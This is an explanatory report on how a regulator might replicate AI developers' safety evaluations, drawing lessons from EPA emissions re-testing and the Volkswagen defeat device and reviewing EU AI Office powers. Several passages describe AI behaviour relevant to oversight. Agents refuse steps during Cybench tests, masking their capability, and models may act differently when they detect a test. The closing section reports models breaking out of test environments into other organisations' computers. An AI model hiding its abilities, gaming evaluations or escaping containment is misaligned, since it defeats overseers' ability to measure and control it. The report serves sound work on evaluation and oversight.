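# Independent replication of AI developers' safety evaluations by a regulator

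## What it means to re-run a developer's safety test

Companies that build advanced AI models (developers) test them before release, both for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for unsafe behaviour. They then cite the results as grounds for releasing the model. Each of these tests, called an evaluation, follows a stated procedure and produces a scored result for what a model can do or tends to do. Replication is any attempt by someone other than the developer to obtain that result again. A licensing body is a public authority whose approval a product needs before anyone may sell or use it. Whether any authority has that power over AI models is a legal question, separate from the practical question of what its officials would have to obtain and do to repeat a developer's test.

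*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of a developer's claim: "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench." HarmBench is a public benchmark (a standard set of test items) for checking whether models refuse harmful requests. An official who wants to check the claim has to know which version of the model was tested, which prompts it received and how many times, and who or what decided whether each reply counted as a refusal. A reply that begins with an apology and then supplies half of the instructions might or might not count, depending on the scoring rule. The official also has to know why 94% is enough, which re-running the test cannot show.

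### Forms of checking, from least effort to most

The easiest check is a close reading of the developer's report. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian government's industry department, lists what a reader should expect to find: the purpose of the test, the method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty in the result and any conflict of interest. The guide also gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 may be no better. A careful reader can in this way catch conclusions that are too strong for the numbers, but cannot catch what the developer left out.

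Re-analysis goes further by recomputing the result from the developer's raw records, without running the test again. These records, or logs, hold the prompts, the model's replies, its use of tools and the grader's verdicts, so an analyst can find mis-scored items as well as arithmetic errors. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases involving AI agents, which are models that work through a task in steps using tools. In one case, a scoring bug had lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on a set of tasks by 16%. In others, agents had found the answers to hacking exercises on public blogs. According to Kirgis and colleagues, reading logs costs far less than running more tests.

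*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports unexpectedly low scores for agents on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. Transcripts of the failed attempts included several in which the agent had declined a step as "too dangerous" or had simply stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found only some of these, because models refuse in many different ways. Counting refusals as failures is a serious error in a licence application, where the developer is arguing that the model *cannot* carry out an attack. It makes the model look less capable than it is, and someone who later persuades the model not to refuse can use abilities that the score did not reflect.

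Re-analysis is weak because the developer supplies the records. If its staff ran a test six times and handed over only the most reassuring run, the logs of that run would still match the reported result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, and to mark every log as a debugging, development or final run. An official with the whole series of logs could at least look for gaps.

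Officials can also watch the developer's staff repeat the test. They see any manual steps missing from the report and learn whether the test produces the same result again. Watching is a weak check for software bugs, though, because a bug can affect the repeated test without any visible sign.

In a re-run, the licensing body repeats the test itself with the developer's own tasks, settings and scoring. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, did something close to this for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a comparison of models on programming tasks. To validate its set-up, it reproduced the scores that OpenAI had reported for its model GPT-5.4. It also found and fixed some faults in the software framework it was using. A re-run is good at exposing selective reporting, because a hand-picked result tends not to recur once the checker has allowed for chance variation between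 runs. It also reveals settings that the developer forgot to mention. It does little about weak elicitation, where testers make too little effort to draw out a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. If the developer gave the model poor tools, the re-run will use the same ones.

In an independent rebuild, the checker tests the same claim with its own tasks, software or scoring. This is the form of re-run most likely to expose weak elicitation or a faulty scoring program by producing a visibly different number. It is also the most expensive, and its result can be hard to interpret. The official must find out which test is wrong if the results disagree, and both teams may have tested for the wrong danger even if they agree.

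Re-running a test takes more work than reading its logs, but it is not always a better check. An analyst with the Cybench logs could find the refusals, whereas an official who re-ran the exercises and looked only at the new score would have reproduced the error and mistaken it for confirmation.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. A public body that re-analyses a developer's logs does only the judging. If it re-runs the test, it also collects evidence, and if it rebuilds the test, it does all three. Across nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, the study found that public bodies were more involved in all three steps when the possible harm was severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and the company's claims were costly to verify. It did not measure whether regimes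 with more public involvement worked better, so its cases are only weak evidence of what governments should do.

### What a re-run needs

The trade name of a model is not enough to repeat a test on it. Taken together, the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and the proposals of Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that an official would have to ask for the following:

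- The exact checkpoint, meaning one saved version of the model, with a hash (a digital fingerprint) to prove its identity. The official also needs to know who hosted it, since two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it.
- The tasks in full, with any reference answers.
- The prompts, including standing instructions that the developer placed ahead of each task.
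- The harness, which is the software around the model: its tools, its limits on length and time, and its scoring code, all in the version that the developer used.
- The settings, such as how much randomness the testers allowed in the replies, how much reasoning the model could do, and whether its safeguards were on.
- The scoring rules, and the name and instructions of any second model that acted as judge.
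- The number of attempts at each task and the rule for combining them. Counting the best of ten attempts measures something different from averaging them.
- The raw logs of the original test, so that when the totals differ the official can find the items on which they part.

Small details in such a record can affect the score. Dubois and colleagues list their settings for Cybench: ten runs of each exercise, up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt, a command line and Python inside an isolated computer, and no limit on how many answers the agent could submit. Someone who repeated the test but allowed only one submission could get a lower score from an identical model.

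Developers rarely release all of this. Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford list five common kinds of safety claim, the materials a checker needs for each, and which of those materials are typically missing.

| Kind of claim | What a checker needs | What is typically missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful prompts | Prompts, judging procedure, model version, scoring rubric | Prompts; instructions to raters; reason for the threshold |
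| Training has reduced harmful outputs | Training configuration, reward model, test pipeline, the model before training | Reward model and pipeline |
| Outside attackers found no serious help with weapons | Test protocol, threshold and the reason for it, scope of the test set | Protocol and reason for the threshold |
| The model resists attempts to get round its safeguards | The attempts, the model's written principles, rubric, checkpoint | The attempts and the rubric |
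| The model poses low risk overall | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A precise method; access for outsiders |

The last column is a generalisation from a paper that argues for a new rule, and individual developers will do better or worse. Some of the secrecy is justified, because working prompts about biological weapons are themselves dangerous. The paper therefore proposes three tiers of disclosure. In the public tier, authors release everything needed to repeat the test. In the controlled tier, a confidential panel or approved auditors see the sensitive material, and the public gets a summary. The restricted tier is for evidence that authors cannot show even in confidence. They may mention the result as background, but may not use it to support a conclusion such as "below the threshold" or "safe to release".

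Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote these rules for a scientific conference and say that the conference would not become a regulator. The tiers still carry over to licensing fairly well. A licensing body would do most of its work in the controlled tier. Under the restricted tier, an applicant who will not show the evidence could not rely on the score. ISED similarly distinguishes what evaluators should tell the public from what they may share with trusted bodies such as governments.

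The Oxford paper gives an invented example of a controlled review of a claim about weapons, based on 2,400 prompts. The imaginary panel accepts the claim with caveats. One is that the judge model disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the developer did not account for this error when comparing its result with the threshold. The same error rate would exceed the failure rate in the HarmBench claim, where only 6% of replies were graded as non-refusals. All of those failures could be grading errors, or the judge could have missed more failures than it found.

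### Tests that software scores and tests that people score

In an automated evaluation, software administers and scores the test, and repeating it takes mainly computing and engineering time. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, is a well-known example. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. The model receives a real report of a fault in an open-source program, along with the code from before the repair, and writes a change. The software then runs tests the model has not seen to check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken. The model passes only if every test passes.

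An evaluation run by hand needs people every time, as participants, expert testers or graders. In OpenAI's GDPval, for example, professionals write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole. To repeat it, a regulator would have to find and train its own reviewers, whose standards might differ from those of the first group. OpenAI describes the approach as resource-intensive.

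The distinction between the two is blurry. Many automated tests use a second AI model as the grader, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare such a grader with human judgement on a sample. The network's guidance does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents or studies of how much a model helps people, all of which matter for safety and are harder to repeat. Even for the simpler automated tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

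### Repeating a faulty test

Re-running a safety test checks only whether it is repeatable, meaning that the same procedure gives the same result again. It does not check whether the test is valid, meaning that it measures what its users think it measures.

SWE-bench Verified shows that even a carefully made benchmark can have serious flaws. Three software experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024, and OpenAI used it as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function name that the problem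 description never mentioned, so valid solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the model had not been asked to build.

The audit also found an error that raises scores. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks, so that material must have been in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. The published percentage is therefore lowered by strict tests and raised by leaked answers, both by unknown amounts, and a perfect re-run would reproduce both errors.

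OpenAI competes on this benchmark and chose problems that its own model had struggled with, so the 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the other 362 problems. Still, the 82 flawed problems are 16% of the full set. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the remaining 19.1 points may have been unattainable.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review classed 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers classed 249 as broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the faulty tests let incomplete repairs pass. CAIS had reproduced OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 on this benchmark. The match is good evidence that both teams ran the test in the same way, but it doesn't show that the tasks were sound.

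Even a test with sound tasks and correct scoring rests on assumptions that its score cannot confirm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) traces the reasoning behind a typical safety claim. The developer thinks of ways a model could cause harm, designs safer stand-in tasks, tries to get the model to do them, and concludes from its failure that the model is not dangerous. For that conclusion to hold, the developer must have thought of every relevant route to harm. The ability to do the stand-in task must also be necessary for doing the harmful one, because otherwise a model could fail the test and still be dangerous. Finally, the testers must have drawn out the model's full ability.

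Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the worry is misuse by people, because experts can study people's methods. They see no clear way to justify them for models that act on their own. They propose that regulation should require developers to publish their assumptions with reasons, that outside experts should review them, and that development should stop where the reasons are inadequate. They also think nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions, so a strict version of the rule would halt a large part of the field. A licensing body could leave out the automatic halt and use the list of assumptions to decide what kind of check each claim needs. An independent rebuild of the test with better prompts and tools can check whether the developer drew out the model's full ability. The other two assumptions need review by people who understand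 the threat, because re-running the test, however well, adds no new evidence about them.

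## Vehicle emissions: a licensing body that re-tests a sample

Carmakers in the United States test their own vehicles for pollution, much as AI developers test their own models. But a carmaker must then get a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling the vehicles, and EPA repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. EPA has regulated vehicle emissions since the 1970s, so there is a long record of what such re-tests catch, as well as a well-documented fraud that they missed.

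### From the manufacturer's test to the certificate

*EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit by the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, describes the certification procedure. A manufacturer sorts its vehicles into test groups that share an engine design and emission controls, and applies for one certificate per group. The application contains the results of five standard tests and evidence that the emission controls will last. It must also list every device that changes how those controls work in response to conditions such as temperature or speed. A device that weakens the controls in normal driving is an illegal "defeat device" unless an exception applies, for example when the engine needs it to avoid damage.

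In each test, a driver runs the car on rollers that imitate the resistance of a road, while equipment collects the exhaust in bags for analysis. The basic city test lasts 1,874 seconds, about half an hour, and federal regulations set the speed at each moment. The other four tests cover motorway driving, hot weather with the air conditioning on, aggressive driving and cold weather. Because the regulations fix the procedure, EPA can repeat a test without asking the manufacturer how it was done.

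*US: Compliance and Enforcement*, a reference page on the TransportPolicy website, describes two further requirements that make the test stricter. The manufacturer must test the version of the car it expects to pollute most within the group. It must also adjust the results for wear, since the car must stay within the limits for its useful life, which the regulations set at up to 120,000 or 150,000 miles.

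### Which vehicles EPA tests again

EPA calls its repeat tests confirmatory testing. Under EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (1999), the rule that created the present system, EPA announces whether it will repeat a test only after the manufacturer has submitted its original results. A manufacturer therefore cannot save its most careful work for vehicles it knows EPA will check.

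*Confirmatory certification testing*, section 86.1835-01 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the agency's powers. EPA may have any test vehicle delivered to a place of its choice, or hold the test at the manufacturer's site on equipment that the manufacturer must provide. Before testing, EPA can generally set any engine parts that a mechanic could adjust to anywhere within their physical range. This prevents a manufacturer from passing with a favourable setting that owners might not keep.

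EPA picks some vehicles at random and targets others. According to *US: Compliance and Enforcement*, a page that relies largely on data from 2007 and 2008, it re-tested about 15% of test groups, with 10% chosen at random and 5% targeted. Most of the targeted vehicles used new technology or a new design, and others had results very close to the limit. EPA also considered the manufacturer's record. An undated EPA filing on the paperwork it requires from carmakers gives a similar range of 10% to 15%. In *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing*, a web page last updated in December 2025, EPA says only that it tests "a portion" of new cars and trucks.

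When EPA decides not to repeat a test, the manufacturer sometimes has to. The current code requires this if the same vehicle configuration has failed a standard before, or if its emissions exceed a percentage of the limit that EPA sets for that model year. The 1999 rule had three more triggers, since removed, all based on fuel economy: a figure higher than expected, a figure close to the threshold for the gas guzzler tax, and a figure that could make the car the most economical in its class. In the last two cases, a small error could be worth a lot of money to the manufacturer.

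A manufacturer that repeats its own test may discover a fluke or a careless mistake, but it is unlikely to discover a faulty instrument that it used both times, and it will not expose its own fraud. This does not count as replication because no outsider is involved. EPA accepted the weaker check partly to save money. It estimated that the whole 1999 reform, which also simplified other parts of certification, would save manufacturers about $55 million a year.

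### When the results differ

For fuel economy, the regulations set a tolerance, meaning a difference between two results that the agency accepts as chance. If a manufacturer's confirmatory test differs from its original test by 3% or more, the manufacturer must test again or accept the lower figure. It can end the process at any stage by accepting the lowest result so far. Suppose the original test gave 30.0 miles per gallon and the confirmatory test gave 29.0. The gap is more than 3%, so the manufacturer must accept 29.0 or test again. If the third result is 28.0, it differs by at least 3% from both earlier results, so the manufacturer must accept 28.0 or test a fourth time.

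The procedure for EPA's own fuel economy tests is in section 600.008 of the code, *Review of fuel economy and CO2 emission data, testing by the Administrator* in the eCFR, the code's online edition. It sets no percentage limit on the difference between EPA's result and the manufacturer's. EPA judges whether the difference is too large and, if it is, repeats the test up to a total of four times, until two of its own results agree or one agrees with the manufacturer's average. In the 1999 rule, EPA said it was already using the 3% criterion for its own re-tests and had found it satisfactory at a reasonable cost.

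For emissions, by contrast, the car has to stay below a limit, whatever figure the manufacturer reported. A manufacturer whose car fails EPA's test may ask for one retest, and the second result is official. If the car fails again, EPA refuses the certificate, and the manufacturer can change the car and apply again. The retest protects a good car from an unlucky failure, but it also helps a borderline one. If a car passes half the time and the two attempts are independent, it has a 75% chance of passing at least one of them.

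| What happens | Result that counts |
|---|---|
| Nobody repeats the test | The manufacturer's original result |
| The manufacturer repeats an emissions test | The manufacturer's confirmatory result |
| EPA repeats an emissions test and the car passes | EPA's result |
| The car fails EPA's emissions test and the manufacturer asks for a retest | EPA's second result |
| EPA's fuel economy result agrees with the manufacturer's | EPA's result |
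| Two of EPA's fuel economy results agree with each other but not with the manufacturer's | The average of EPA's two results |
| EPA runs four fuel economy tests and finds no agreement | None: EPA rejects the vehicle |

Under another rule, if a manufacturer tests the same car several times before submitting its data, the last test counts. The company therefore may not pick the best result from the series, but the rule alone does not stop it from testing until it gets a good one.

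If EPA re-tests a car and finds that the manufacturer's equipment or procedures do not give results comparable with its own, it accepts none of that manufacturer's data for certification until the manufacturer explains the difference and shows that the data are valid. Re-testing 15% of applications can therefore put pressure on manufacturers over the other 85%, because a bad result casts doubt on those too.

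EPA can issue a conditional certificate while its own re-test is pending. If the car later fails, EPA suspends the certificate and the manufacturer must immediately stop putting the affected vehicles on the market. By producing cars under a conditional certificate, the manufacturer also agrees to recall any that don't meet the standard and repair them at no cost to their owners.

### Checking the cars that people buy

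Certification tests use cars that the manufacturer prepares before mass production. In the mid-1970s, EPA found that some production cars exceeded emissions limits even though their prototypes had passed. It responded with selective enforcement audits, in which it could order a manufacturer to test cars straight from the assembly line. EPA didn't have to give notice, and the manufacturer paid for the tests. If a model failed, EPA could suspend or revoke its certificate.

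According to *US: Compliance and Enforcement*, manufacturers were soon voluntarily testing 100 times as many cars as EPA was auditing, and by the mid-1980s failures had become rare. This is the best evidence from the programme's history that a few official checks can change what companies do, but it is only a before-and-after comparison, and better engineering may explain some of the improvement.

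EPA then moved its staff to testing used cars, and when the page was written it had not audited new cars in this way for some years. The rules for new-car audits were still in the Code of Federal Regulations as of January 2026. Manufacturers must now borrow privately owned cars, test them at about 10,000 and 50,000 miles, and report the results. EPA also tests some used cars itself. In 2007, it tested 142 vehicles from 47 test groups. Nine vehicles from five groups failed, but only one group's failures were extensive enough to need further investigation.

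### Cost, staff and the programme in 2026

Manufacturers pay for their own certification tests, confirmatory tests at their own sites, audits and the tests they must run on used cars. Congress funds EPA's part. EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026) lists science and technology spending for its vehicle and fuel programme of $111.6 million in 2025 and $109.8 million in 2026, with a request for $104.0 million in 2027. The programme also covers fuels and the writing of new standards, so these figures are an upper bound on what this account spends on re-testing cars. The requested cut is about 5%, compared with the 52% cut that the president's budget proposes for EPA as a whole.

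Associated Press (2017) reported that the Ann Arbor laboratory had 425 employees, some of whom did research instead of checking manufacturers' results. The laboratory has been accredited since 2012 under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, according to EPA's *Vehicle and Engine Emissions Testing*. An outside body has therefore checked the laboratory's own methods, which matters when EPA tells a manufacturer that its data are wrong.

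The laboratory was still operating in April 2026, when EPA reported a visit by its deputy administrator. Its legal task had narrowed in February, when EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed the agency's greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Mondaq's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) explains that the limits on nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and other local pollutants remain, as do the fuel economy standards. The repeal removed references to greenhouse gases from the confirmatory testing section of the Code of Federal Regulations but left the rest of the procedure unchanged. In May, EPA proposed delaying stricter limits on local pollutants for some vehicles until model year 2029 and changing some of the certification tests.

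It is hard for outsiders to tell how much re-testing EPA now does. Its latest compliance report, issued in April 2019, covers model years 2014 to 2017, according to EPA's web page *Compliance Activity Reports for Vehicles and Engines* as of December 2025.

### Volkswagen's software

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University tested diesel cars on the road instead of on laboratory rollers. EPA first learned of a problem with Volkswagen's cars from the study, which was commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit. In September 2015, EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that turned the emission controls fully on when it detected a standard test and switched off key parts of them in ordinary driving. Cars with the 2.0-litre diesel engine emitted up to 40 times the permitted pollution on the road. In November, EPA made a similar accusation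 about the 3.0-litre engine, alleging emissions of nine times the limit.

By January 2017, the US government's case had led to $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties and the indictment of six Volkswagen executives and employees.

EPA could have repeated the standard tests on every Volkswagen diesel without finding the fraud. Its staff would have accurately measured the same low emissions as the company, because the software would have responded to their tests in the same way. A tighter tolerance would not have helped either. Since 1972, EPA had gone from one standard test to five to better reflect real driving, but it published all five procedures, and Volkswagen's software could detect them.

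EPA gave the inspector general three reasons for missing the fraud. Diesels were a very small share of cars and did not seem to merit special attention. Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, although the law required it to. And EPA had relied entirely on the standard tests for its confirmatory testing, so it could not detect a device built to recognise them. The second reason is a weak excuse, because a company that intends to cheat will not disclose it.

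The EPA Office of Inspector General lists six enforcement cases over defeat devices and related violations between 1973 and 2003, including one in 1974 against Volkswagen for failing to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. Outside experts nevertheless told the office that there had been no clear warning sign before the Volkswagen scandal, and that most people had expected the threat of penalties and a ruined reputation to deter a large carmaker from cheating. Roadside sensors in Colorado had also recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagen cars before the West Virginia study, but analysts noticed this only when they re-examined the data after the scandal. EPA used such data irregularly at the time, partly because their quality was uncertain and preparing them took staff time.

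### What the agency changed

Within days of making its accusation public, EPA warned manufacturers that it might now test any vehicle under any conditions that drivers could reasonably encounter. In this "special testing", staff vary the standard driving schedules, invent new ones, or fit portable equipment to a car and measure its exhaust on the road. Manufacturers know that these tests take place, but EPA does not tell them what the tests will be. Special testing soon led EPA to accuse a second company, Fiat Chrysler, in January 2017 of using an illegal defeat device in diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Dodge Ram trucks from model years 2014 to 2016.

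The inspector general concluded in 2018 that EPA's controls were now effective and gave "reasonable assurance" of detecting fraud, but stressed that no system can give absolute assurance. The auditors visited the laboratory, examined its records and interviewed people inside and outside the agency. They did not investigate how well the controls had worked before 2015. The discovery of other defeat devices is good evidence that special testing can find them, but it doesn't show how many the agency still misses.

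The report also found that EPA had no written procedure for special testing, and the auditors feared that EPA might stop the testing if its budget was tight. EPA had no formal assessment of its risks and no good measure of the programme's success. The number of staff who checked light-duty vehicles had stayed flat since 2012, while their work had grown with more applications for certificates, more cars on the road and the addition of special testing. The auditors made seven recommendations on these and other matters, including regular use of roadside sensor data, and EPA agreed to all of them.

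Audits also uncovered a simpler way for a repeat test to go wrong, which is to reuse an incorrect figure from the manufacturer. A laboratory sets the rollers using the car's road load, the force from tyres, air resistance and other sources that holds the car back. Manufacturers supply this figure. If it is too low, the engine has less work to do on the rollers, and the car appears cleaner and more economical than it is. EPA would get the same misleading result if it copied the figure into its own test. When it checked the road loads, it found violations that led to a $100 million civil penalty.

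### What carries over to AI models

Several parts of the procedure would work for AI safety tests with little change. A developer could hand over its final results and logs before it learned which tests the licensing body would repeat. The body could choose some tests at random, so that any result might be checked, and target others where the score fell just short of a danger threshold or where the developer had made mistakes before. It could also decide in advance how many times to repeat a disputed test and whose result would count. If a developer's results kept differing from the body's, the body could refuse the rest of them until the developer explained why.

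Officials could set a tolerance in advance, as EPA does, but could not reuse its 3% figure, which EPA chose for a physical measurement under tightly controlled conditions. The model in the Canadian guide got 83 of 100 questions right. A second score 3% lower would be about 80 or 81, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. Each AI test would need its own tolerance, based on its number of tasks and the variation between runs.

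The harness resembles the road-load figure because a re-run copies its limits on time and tools from the developer. EPA can adjust an engine within its physical range, and officials could similarly vary the harness's limits to see whether the score changes. EPA also requires tests of the dirtiest version of a car. A regulator could likewise require a developer to test the most capable configuration that it plans to release.

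Re-testing is easier for EPA than it would be for an AI licensing body, because EPA wrote the standard tests and can use the same rollers and gas analysers on every manufacturer's cars. AI developers mostly choose their own tests and build their own harnesses, so a licensing body would have to learn new procedures for each applicant or impose common ones. A common test would be cheaper to repeat, but developers could train their models to do well on it. The inspector general found that the gap between laboratory and road emissions had widened over time as car manufacturers likewise tuned their vehicles for the standard tests.

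A car also changes slowly after it leaves the factory, and EPA can borrow one from its owner years later to see how it has aged. But a developer can replace a model's checkpoint or alter its safeguards overnight and keep the same product name. An approval would therefore have to identify the checkpoint and specify which changes require a new test. Surprise tests of the version customers are using would serve the same purpose as EPA's assembly-line audits.

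Special testing is harder to copy. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, even if the developer did not intend this. Officials can vary the test and keep their versions secret, as EPA does. But EPA can also drive a car on a road and measure its emissions directly. A licensing body cannot let a model attack a real power grid to see whether it can, so it has to use stand-in tasks.

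## Who has the power to re-run AI safety tests

The EPA can repeat a carmaker's test and refuse a certificate if the car fails. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York do not require such a certificate, but the EU does have the power to test models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude) and evaluate it. Developers do not need the Office's approval to put a model on sale, and the model can stay on sale while the Office examines it.

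### When the AI Office may test a model

The power comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Article 92*, an online edition of the provision as it stood in July 2026, gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may test a model to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also test one of the most capable models to investigate "systemic risks" across the EU, in particular after a formal warning from a panel of independent scientists. These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over a model. In either case, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

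The EPA can pick a car to test at random, but the AI Office needs a reason that fits one of the two grounds, and wanting to keep developers honest may not be enough. The systemic risk ground is broad, since the Office does not have to wait for the scientists' warning. It might allow routine checks of every leading model, though nobody has yet tried that reading.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes Article 92 as the middle step of three. Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can demand access to the model. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with the law, reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model from the market. A re-run would probably need Article 91 as well as Article 92, because access to the model doesn't include the developer's tasks, settings, scoring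 rules and logs. Officials could request those as information. Before demanding access, they may also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing, which would be a good time to ask about manual steps that the written report leaves out.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting. Article 101 of the Act applies the same 3% ceiling to refusing access as to other breaches, though Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for refusal. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A fine that large discourages developers from refusing access to hide a bad result.

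### What the Office may ask for

Article 92 mentions only interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026 and in force from 10 August, sets more detailed rules. Each decision demanding access must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the regulation lists what access may include.

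The most limited form of access is an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. Because the model runs on the developer's computers, officials cannot confirm for themselves which version is answering. If they obtain the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, they can check the hash, run the model on their own machines and repeat the test on the same version a year later. They would then need suitable hardware and strong protection against theft. Access to the developer's hosting infrastructure lets officials inspect what is running without moving the weights.

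The Office may also demand access "to inspect and modify the system state" during a test. Officials could then look inside the model for signs that it recognises the test, or change a setting partway through and watch the effect. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees have, which often includes versions that customers never see, some with few safeguards. An official who could test only the public version might mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it, as in the Cybench example.

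Developers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation, and the Office may set minimum speeds. Without these rules, a developer could grant a request for access and still make a re-run impractical by applying its ordinary customer limits. For example, ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench exercises would use 1 billion tokens if every attempt reached the limit of 2.5 million. That would take more than eleven days through an interface that handled 1,000 tokens a second, or about 28 hours at 10,000 tokens a second.

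The Commission may require a developer to switch off logging that would record the officials' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could read the Office's private tasks and use them to train its next model, or recognise the officials' account and treat it differently. When the Office re-runs the developer's own tasks exactly, keeping their content secret matters less because the developer already has them, but it still helps to hide which tasks the officials chose and what they found. Developers also use logs to spot dangerous behaviour, so when logging is off, the Office has to do that monitoring itself. It must also keep its own complete record if it wants anyone to be able to check its result.

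### Who may run the test for the Office

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or by public tender, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. A standing list would save time when officials need to test a model soon after its release.

When it assesses an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a developer. It must also consider the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission, and contracts with the developer in question or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. These links do not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict bar would be hard to apply. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the leading models as even thinner than the AI Office's own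 staff, and a firm with relevant experience may well have gained it by working for a developer.

The developer can object to an expert, giving reasons, but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the expert's independence is in serious doubt or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. Experts must have suitable security in place before they start. These conditions matter most when the tests involve weapons or unreleased models, because a careless expert could do more damage than an inaccurate score would.

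### When a bad result can keep a model off the market

Under Article 5 of the regulation, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, including a ban on making a model available, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it makes a *prima facie* finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination.

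Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 10% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and the AI Office gets 30% with the same harness. The gap alone would not justify a ban. EU officials would have to connect it to a legal duty, for example by arguing that the developer had not properly assessed the risk, and then show that the matter was urgent. A licensing system would put the burden of proof on the developer, because the regulator could withhold approval until the developer explained the difference and showed that its evidence was sound.

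If the Commission moves towards a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to reply to its preliminary findings. The developer can also obtain the documents those findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full documents under strict terms, although the Commission can withhold some of them in exceptional cases and does not have to disclose its internal documents. Access to the documents helps replication because the developer's experts can look for mistakes in the officials' re-run, but it may also make private test tasks less secret once the Office relies on them as evidence.

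### Can the Office test a model before release?

The EPA tests cars before they reach customers, but it is less clear that the AI Office can test models before release. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, quotes the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On a narrow reading, the Office would have to wait until release. But the guide also quotes Commission guidelines that mention requests for access "throughout the entire model lifecycle", which suggests a wider reading.

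The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the EU's AI Act covered models that escaped during testing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German article based partly on the Euronews report, said specialists thought the Act did not apply to these incidents. A Commission representative disagreed, saying it could apply if a model broke out of its test environment and affected the EU market. That argument would cover an escape, but it gives officials little help if they want to repeat an ordinary test on a model that is still in the laboratory.

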